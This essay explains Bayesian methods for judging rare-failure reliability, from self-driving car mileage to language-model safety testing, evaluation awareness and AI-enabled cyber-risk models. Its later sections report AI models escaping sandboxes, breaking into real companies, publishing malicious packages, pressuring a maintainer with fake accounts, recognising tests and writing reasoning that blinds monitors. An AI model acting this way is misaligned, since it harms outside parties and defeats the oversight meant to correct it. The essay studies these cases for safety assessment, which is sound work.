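Under some stated prior beliefs, a single failure reduces the worst-case estimate of future reliability to zero. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider software that acts on demand, such as an emergency braking system, and ask how likely it is to handle its next demands without failure. Suppose an assessor states only that they are 90% sure the chance of failure per demand is at most 1 in 10,000. After a single failure,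 the prior that fits this belief and gives the worst prediction puts the 90% on a failure chance of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the other 10% on software that fails almost every time. The worst-case probability of future success is then zero, even if the software has handled a million demands correctly.

This result is hard to believe about software with a million successes, but Salako and Muhammad defend it because it shows what the assessor's beliefs did not rule out. The assessor can avoid it by dividing the possible failure rates into at least three ranges and giving some probability to the software being very good but imperfect.

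### Software that changes during testing

Developers update their software throughout testing, so a fleet rarely finishes 100 million miles with the software it started with. A death would probably lead to a redesign, and the old record might then provide little evidence about the new car's safety.

Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. With a uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure to have a 99% probability of handling the next 46. If it fails on the hundredth demand, it must then handle another 4,602 without failure if the count restarts, or another 9,129 if the failure stays in the record.

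Clean miles driven by an earlier version can count towards a new one if the assessor states how sure they are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues proved a second theorem for this case. In the running example, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse keeps the full 95.7% confidence. If the assessor is 99% sure, confidence in the new version before it has driven a mile is 94.5%. It falls to 84% if they are 90% sure and to 73% if they are 80% sure. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

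More clean miles by the old version can lower confidence in the new one. The worst prior puts all of the assessor's 1% doubt about the update on the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. Clean miles by the old version are not evidence against that possibility. With a billion of them, confidence in the new version is 97%, but with five billion it drops to 37%, because the prior's main alternative is an old version with a rate of exactly 1 in a billion, and five billion clean miles would be surprising at that rate. A real assessor would conclude that the old version was much better than its goal and that the new one probably is too. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to the danger of the update, but it is a reason for the assessor to state more beliefs.

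Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found a similar pattern when the assessor doubts that outcomes on different miles are independent. A sudden change in driving conditions could cause a string of failures, and a car that fails in bursts can go a long way between them. A very long record without failures may therefore come from a dangerous car that has not yet encountered the conditions that trigger them. A few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they are evidence against bursts. Test miles may also be easier than later ones, and this problem is worse with AI systems that can recognise a test.

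Some researchers have looked for a trend in disengagements, which occur when a human driver takes over from the software. Disengagements are much more common than deaths, and their rate has fallen as the technology has improved. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning tests but unsafe as evidence that a car is ready. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a real danger. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and watch it less, which would lower the count without making the car safer. Even a real downward trend cannot show that the latest update was an improvement.

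### Records that leave out the kind of failure

The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad is about how much detail failure records contain. Their example is a safety monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard, but a basic log might record only that it failed.

Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the kind of failure. After one failure it can matter a great deal, and the assessor with the less detailed log may end up more confident. This can happen when an assessor has set a lower limit on the monitor's total failure rate but not on the rate of each kind of failure. If the log shows that the monitor missed a hazard, then under the worst prior a good monitor would never do so, and confidence drops to zero permanently. An assessor who knows only that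 some failure happened cannot draw that conclusion, and can regain confidence with more testing.

Setting a lower limit for each kind of failure avoids the zero. But after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who knows the kind of failure still needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95%, a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the kind of failure would require. Salako and Muhammad recommend that anyone with an incomplete log calculate the result for every possible combination of failures and use the lowest.

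Their results apply only between significant software updates. They also assume the correct answer in each case is known, although working out whether a car needed to brake often requires simulating what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

### Expanding the fleet in stages

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the difficult choice of when to allow driverless cars on the road. Cars allowed early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash caused by immature technology could produce a backlash that stops the industry. Companies usually start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong.

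In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how quickly a fleet can grow in this way. They estimate the probability of no accident over a limited amount of future driving, which is much easier to support than a claim of a very low death rate. The "confidence horizon" is how far the fleet can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an accepted level, and each mile driven without an accident extends it.

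A simple case shows why this works. Suppose that a regulator is 90% sure that the software will never kill anyone and has no view about how dangerous it is otherwise. The fleet then drives n miles without a death. Let y be the probability that dangerous software would have produced the same record. The probability of another n miles without a death is

(0.9 + 0.1y²) / (0.9 + 0.1y)

This is never below 97.4%, whatever the value of y. A million clean miles therefore justify another million at a risk of at most 2.6%, and the resulting two million justify two million more. If the fleet doubles in size, it will cover those miles in half the time.

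The approach suits the early stages best. If driverless cars drove the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, at a rate of 1 death per billion miles, they would kill about 3,000 people a year, so no regulator could require a year without deaths. The case for allowing the earliest miles also depends almost entirely on the 90% figure, and other road users bear the risk if that figure is wrong.

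### What operators' records can support

According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes. Two of the crashes caused injuries and none was fatal. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for injury crashes runs from about 48 to 556 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, lies inside that interval, so the record could not show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

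Whether Google's cars crashed more often overall than human drivers depends on which human crash rate the analyst uses. Seven of Google's 11 crashes were too minor to require an official report. The other four amount to about 308 crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than the 190 that human drivers report but lower than an estimate of 382 that includes unreported crashes.

By 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, Zhao and colleagues report. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 15 reported injuries, and the chance of eight or fewer would be only 3%. A record of this size can therefore support a claim about injuries if the roads and the reporting are comparable. It is too short to support a claim about deaths, because even if nobody died, the Rule of Three gives an upper limit of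 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. A record with no deaths would raise an assessor's confidence in the cars' safety only from 90% to 91.5%.

Test cars have usually carried trained drivers ready to take over, so the cars' safety records measure the software and the driver together. Miles driven with no one at the wheel are better evidence about the software.

Fleets have grown since 2020, and 300 million miles without a death would support the claim about deaths even with no prior confidence in the car. But a car with a true rate of 1 death in a billion miles would have a 26% chance of at least one death over that distance. Under a flat prior, one death would raise the required distance to about 470 million miles, even if the car's true rate met the goal.

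## Safety tests of language models

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Before releasing one, its developer tests, for example, whether it will take unauthorised actions or help someone make a chemical weapon. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. If 1,000 queries produce no harmful answer, the Rule of Three puts the rate of harmful answers below 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean three million harmful answers daily.

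Showing that a language model has a low failure rate by counting its safe answers takes a very large number of queries, just as showing that a car has one takes hundreds of millions of miles of road testing. But a language model is easier to study than a car in one respect, because a tester can put the same query to it hundreds of times or calculate the probability of an answer that it did not give.

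### Forecasting from the worst queries

A language model generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and then answer it. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query its elicitation probability. A model could refuse two queries in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. The refusal of the first query is a kind of near miss, like a shuttle flight that landed safely with O-ring damage.

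As people send more queries, the worst of them gets worse. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d × ln(n)

where c and d are constants. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and 1 query in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in 1,000. As powers of ten these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when the number of queries grew tenfold. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10^−2.25, or 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 49.

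Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test. They expect a line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale.

The same fit gives the chance of at least one harmful answer during the whole period of use. This can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

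To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence, then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. In a second experiment, they varied the standing instructions a business might give a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For comparison, they also forecast from a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries rather than only the ten worst.

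The table converts their average errors into factors. A factor of 50 means the forecast was typically 50 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error using the ten worst | Error using all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |
| Share of instructions leading to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

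The method is clearly better than the log-normal curve, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The errors leaned towards caution, since the method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

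The largest real set had 90,000 queries, and resampling extended one of the checks to 500,000. Forecasts for millions or billions of queries are therefore untested extrapolations, and small errors in the slope can change them a great deal. In the example above, a query with an elicitation probability of 10% should turn up about once in 7 million. If the exponent shrank by 15% with each factor of ten instead of 25%, such a query would turn up once in 6 billion.

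Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, although people who want harmful answers will change their approach when one fails. The method works best for short answers, because a tester can sample them hundreds of times. It is less suited to long tasks, which are harder to repeat. Some of the runs in which Claude models broke into real companies in 2026 took more than 30 hours.

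### Pooling related tests

A single long task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so testers often have only a few results for each kind of task. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a statistical package for this situation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes how the package combines results from related tests, much as statisticians combined the records of different rocket programmes to estimate the shuttle's risk.

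Test results come in layers. A model makes several attempts at each question, the questions belong to topics, and the topics belong to broader fields such as coding or cybersecurity. HiBayES estimates all the layers together with a logistic regression, roughly of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the field + effect of the question

where p is the chance of success, or of misbehaviour, on one attempt. The effects within a layer share a common distribution, as the rocket programmes' failure rates did.

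Suppose a model sabotages its work in 1, 2 and 3 of 20 runs on three related tests, and in none of 20 runs on a fourth. Based on its own runs alone, the estimated rate for the fourth test is zero. Pooling all 80 runs gives 7.5%. A Beta(2, 18) prior based on the other three tests has their average of 10% and the weight of 20 runs, and it gives an estimate of 2/40, or 5%, for the fourth. HiBayES uses a different formula, but it also pulls each test's estimate toward the results of related tests.

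A Bayesian analysis also gives a whole posterior, which matters when a safety policy sets a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who becomes concerned once a model answers more than 25% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. A model that answers 4 out of 20 correctly scores 20%, but under a uniform prior there is a 37% chance that its true rate is above 25%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison of four methods, found that hierarchical models gave less biased estimates on question-and-answer tests. On tests of longer tasks, their estimate of the benefit of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the main alternative's estimate.

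Pooling helps less when every test is clean. If ten tests of 20 runs each find no misbehaviour and all measure the same risk, the 200 clean runs put that risk below 1.5% at the 95% level. If the risks are unrelated, each must be estimated from only 20 runs, and the limit is about 14%. Ten clean results contain almost no information about how much the underlying risks differ, so the prior largely determines how far to pool them. The tests may also share a flaw, in which case pooling would narrow the credible interval without correcting the error.

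### CENTRY

A test before release can't cover changes that come later, such as new software, new data or new kinds of user. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that keeps revising the estimated risk while an AI system is in use. (Geetha Raju is not the Raju who studied reactor accidents.) They define risk as expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up, and divide it among three components:

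total risk ≈ risk from the data + risk from the hardware + risk from the model

Each component starts with a prior based on specialists' knowledge of it and has a limit on the risk it may contribute. CENTRY predicts the system's interaction with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. It then infers which component's risk would best explain any difference and updates the probabilities. It tracks the fast-changing interaction separately from the three slow-changing risks, so that one unusual conversation does not immediately count as a lasting fault. If a component's estimated risk rises too high, CENTRY changes how the system uses that component.

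Banerjee and Raju list a design and mathematical guarantees as their contributions, but no test on real data. Their demonstration is an "illustrative example", and the guarantees depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

Behaviour alone may not show which component caused a surprising result. If a fault in the data and a fault in the model would make the result equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Estimating the risk of catastrophic harm also requires someone to specify how bad and how probable each outcome would be, and months of ordinary use may contain no example to learn from.

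### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, so a model that recognised one could behave well during the test but not afterwards.

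Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases and an 80% chance that it never misbehaves. The model then passes 200 tests. If the tests are representative of real cases, a model that misbehaves 5% of the time would have a 0.95^200 chance of passing them all, or about 1 in 29,000. The tester's probability that the model misbehaves would then fall from 20% to about 1 in 114,000.

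Now suppose that the misbehaving model would recognise 96% of the tests and behave well in all of those. It would misbehave in 5% of the remaining 4%, or 0.2% of all tests. Its chance of passing 200 tests is 0.998^200, or 67%, and the posterior probability is

0.2 × 0.67 / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8) = 14.3%

The 200 tests almost rule out the hypothesis in one case but hardly change its probability in the other. The table shows how the result depends on the share of tests the model recognises.

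| Share of tests recognised | Unrecognised tests, on average | Probability of misbehaviour after 200 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0.001% |
| 43% | 114 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 20 | 8.4% |
| 96% | 8 | 14.3% |
| 99% | 2 | 18.4% |
| 100% | 0 | 20% |

A model could recognise nearly half the tests without weakening the evidence much, because more than 100 would still go unrecognised. If it recognised 96%, only about eight would. Reducing the 20% to 1% takes about 63 tests if the model recognises none of them, and about 1,600 if it recognises 96%. A tester with a limited budget may therefore do better by making a few tests realistic than by running many more of the same kind.

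But a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently outside tests. A well-behaved model that was good at noticing tests would raise the same suspicion, so the 96% is not in itself evidence of bad intentions. The 14.3% figure applies only if any misbehaving model would hide its misbehaviour in tests. If the tester instead divides the 20% equally between a model that hides its misbehaviour and one that misbehaves even in tests, 200 clean tests reduce the total to 7.7%, almost all of it on the model that hides.

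It would be more useful to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 contains little about this. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is stricter than whether the model considered the possibility of a test, so the 43% does not contradict the 96%. But a choice can change for better or worse, and cheema found almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

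### A fall from 59% to zero

In September 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, when they could not finish a coding task inside it. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

This fall could in principle have happened because the models recognised the tests. If Opus 5 were no better than Mythos 5 but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would need to recognise about 75% of the tests to get from 59% to 15%. Mythos 5.1 would need to recognise nearly all of them.

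In the audit figures that cheema quotes, test awareness seemed to affect a choice in only 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. At those rates, perfect behaviour in recognised tests would have lowered the 59% figure only to about 40%. The comparison is rough because the audits and the sandbox tests used different scenarios, but it suggests that test recognition alone does not explain the fall.

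Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may treat the people and systems it meets as fake. In another test, on a simulated internet, Anthropic gave its models an exercise they could not solve by permitted means. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its written reasoning. Tests like this one could overstate the danger in real use, especially as Anthropic used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour.

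Calling a situation simulated is a weak excuse for a model's bad behaviour in a test if the model would do the same to real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

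Testers can measure how a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behavior by changing the evidence it sees. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, restarting it from points in a transcript where it had attacked a real company. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. The rate was 67% when testers added a record showing that the company was a real, long-established business. It fell to 23% with a notice on the system that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. Evidence about permission therefore affected this model's behavior much more than evidence that the target was real.

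### Break-ins to real systems

The transcript came from one of several accidents during cybersecurity testing. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and the company disclosed a fourth in September.

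All four incidents happened in exercises where a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.
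- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target, tried to abandon the task eight times, and then entered an outside party's system.

A fifth case came from UK AISI, which had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm followed.

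Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real. Passing any number of other kinds of tests would have added little evidence about how the models would behave in that situation. This failure of coverage could have happened even if the models had never recognised that they were being tested.

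The incidents also rule out the hypothesis that these models never misbehave, at least when they run without the safeguards of the public versions. Their rate of misbehavior is much harder to estimate because it depends on which runs count as trials.

| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search of its records | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
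| UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the UK figures, which cover any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations. The low rates come mostly from runs in which a model could not get out of the test environment or had no reason to try. They are the wrong rates for predicting what a capable model will do when it has an attack to carry out, an impossible task and an open connection. The UK record is closer to that situation, and with a uniform prior the 95% credible interval for its rate is about 12% to 35%. But it covers one model without its usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

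### One observation or seven

Anthropic's four incidents occurred in seven runs. All seven were in tests built by the same outside partner, and all had internet access by mistake. The runs can count as one observation or seven, depending on the question, just as the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima can count as one or three.

For the chance that a test environment has an unnoticed connection to the internet, they are close to a single observation, since a misunderstanding between Anthropic and this partner lay behind them all. For the chance that a model attacks real systems once it has a connection, they contain more information, because four different models faced several different exercises. Even so, the four runs by Opus 4.7 had the same instructions and the same unlucky choice of company name. A standard formula for the effective number of observations among n related ones is

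n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between them. With no correlation, the four runs count as four. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2. Estimating the attack rate would also require the number of runs in which a model had the same opportunity and left it alone.

The incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI involved three different routes to the internet: a software flaw, a misconfiguration and a deliberate choice. They are therefore better evidence of a general problem than three more runs of one exercise would be. If the observation period is the year and a half from February 2025, when Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests, three events and a flat prior give a Gamma(4, 1.5) posterior, with a mean of 2.7 events a year and a 95% credible interval from 0.7 to 5.8. Counting harmful runs instead, with OpenAI's incident as one, gives 17 events and an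 interval from 7 to 18 a year. The second interval is much narrower relative to its mean, but the extra precision is false because harmful runs come in clusters. Neither estimate accounts for the changes the three organisations have since made to their test environments.

A single run can also be falsely reassuring. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three models it had examined, stopped once it identified a target as real. When researchers later restarted the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns.

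### Incidents that nobody noticed

The incidents were disclosed within about seven weeks but took place over a longer period. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026 and others in April. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed the January case. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. An analyst in June 2026 would have seen a record of zero events for Claude, although models had already broken into real systems.

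If harmful events occur at rate λ and a monitor catches each one independently with probability d, the probability of no alarms over a period E is e^(−λdE). It would be e^(−λE) if the monitor caught every event. A year without an alarm therefore provides as much evidence about λ as d years without an alarm from a perfect monitor. For example, if the monitor catches one event in ten, ten years without an alarm provide as much evidence as one year with a perfect monitor.

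This fraction could fall as models change. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Anyone who uses a record with no detected incidents to estimate the risk of losing control of AI therefore needs a separate estimate of d, which should come from planted incidents that the monitor's designers have not seen.

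## Cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI

In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group running a spying campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases.

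Police and security companies have years of records on ordinary cyberattacks, but few on attacks with capable AI, which are still new. An analyst can therefore estimate the ordinary risk from data, but has to rely on judgement to estimate how much AI changes it. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for combining the data with the judgement.

### Splitting an attack into stages

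*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining every kind of attacker, target and method would give about 560. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, SaferAI picked nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI. They range from an amateur sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or access, to a leading state's spies stealing missile designs.

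Each scenario uses the same formula:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 gangs each attack 20 small companies a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $25 million.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, and keeps only those where failure would end the attack. In the example, a gang might have a 25% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of then taking over an administrator's account, and a 40% chance of spreading to other machines, which gives a 5% chance of success overall.

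The arithmetic is the same as in a probabilistic risk assessment for a reactor, and it similarly leaves out routes that analysts have not thought of. Analysts normally add a small "leak" probability to account for these. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so an unforeseen kind of attack adds nothing to the total.

The third step is to estimate every quantity as it would be in a world without useful AI. SaferAI used police reports, security companies' statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. These records are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

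An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review, SaferAI falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. Under a uniform prior, this result gives a 95% posterior probability that the reviewer's chance of spotting a false value is above 47%. That is mildly reassuring, though much depends on how far off the false values were.

### Mapping test scores to changes in risk

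The fourth step is to choose tests of AI ability. SaferAI looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The best scores available to SaferAI in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

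No data connect these scores to real break-ins, so the fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. The experts imagine a gang with full access to an AI model that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They estimate, for example, the gang's chance of getting into a company's network. For each question they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. After a discussion led by superforecasters, each expert answers again individually.

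The experts did this for about five levels of difficulty, including levels that no model had reached. When a better model comes out, an analyst can use its score to look up the estimated risk without assembling a new panel.

The work is demanding. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

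Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider uncertainty ranges when they were further from the group average. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some of the experts were probably too sure of themselves, but this doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

The last step is a simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the yearly loss. The results of many runs form a distribution of possible losses.

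Using a single expert for each run affects the estimate. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors in the formula by 20%, and another thinks it doubles each of them. Their totals are 2.1 and 16 times the baseline, with an average of 9. Mixing the two experts' answers within a run would lower the average to 6.6 and hide how far apart they are. However, the average of 9 comes mostly from the more alarmed expert's answers. The real panel's results were skewed in the same way, with a mean higher than three quarters of the simulated losses.

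### Results from the nine models

The estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was considerably higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, the estimated risk increased most for phishing by amateurs, because AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails.

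None of the four factors was the main cause across all the scenarios. Small changes in several of them can add up to a large one. In the made-up example, suppose AI raises the number of gangs to 60, attempts per gang to 25, the success rate to 8% and the damage to $600,000. The yearly loss rises from $25 million to $72 million, although no single factor has risen by more than 60%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. One reason is that the human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

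Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but the choice between them matters more than most of the differences between scenarios that the report discusses.

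In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI *lowers* the risk. Part of their reasoning was that unreliable AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. Another part of the fall comes from the shape of their answers. For quantities, SaferAI fits a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

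Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million, with a range from $0.1 million to $13 million and a mean of $2.85 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million but gives a narrower range of $0.6 million to $1.8 million, the mean falls by 58% to $1.2 million, even though the expert believes AI makes a typical attack worse. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in their results, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

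### A small Bayesian network

SaferAI describes each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

Jackson and colleagues propose such networks as a remedy for vague safety policies. AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, but they seldom define these words. A few have set numerical limits. The company Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks but later dropped it. A network could instead estimate the probability that a given harm occurs.

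The phishing case study uses an illustrative network to link attackers' abilities, such as how well AI writes, and defences, such as email filters, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in emails from an automated AI system. The rate was about the same for emails from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

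A smaller network with four nodes shows how the calculation works. The nodes are whether a new AI model writes phishing emails as well as an expert, whether it passes a test of persuasive writing, whether its email gets past a company's filter, and whether an employee clicks. The first node influences the other three, and an email must get past the filter before anyone can click on it. The analyst starts with a 30% probability that the model writes at expert level. All the numbers except the two click rates are made up.

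| | If the model writes at expert level | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the test | 90% | 20% |
| Its email gets past the filter | 60% | 40% |
| The employee clicks on an email that gets through | 54% | 12% |

Before the test, the probability that an email leads to a click is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.12 = 13.1%

The model then passes the test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it writes at expert level becomes

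0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 65.9%

Replacing 30% with 65.9% in the first calculation raises the risk of a click from 13.1% to 23.0%. If the model had failed the test, the risk would have fallen to 6.2%.

The analyst put the chance of a pass at 41%. Weighted by the chances of passing and failing, the average of 23.0% and 6.2% is 13.1%, the same as the estimate before the test. This average always equals the earlier estimate, so an honest analyst can't expect a planned test to lower the estimated risk on average.

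Evidence about an effect can also change the probability of its cause in the network. If there has been no test, but an employee clicks on the first email the model writes, the probability that the model writes at expert level rises from 30% to 74%. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning and consider it one of the method's main attractions.

### Forecasts and updates

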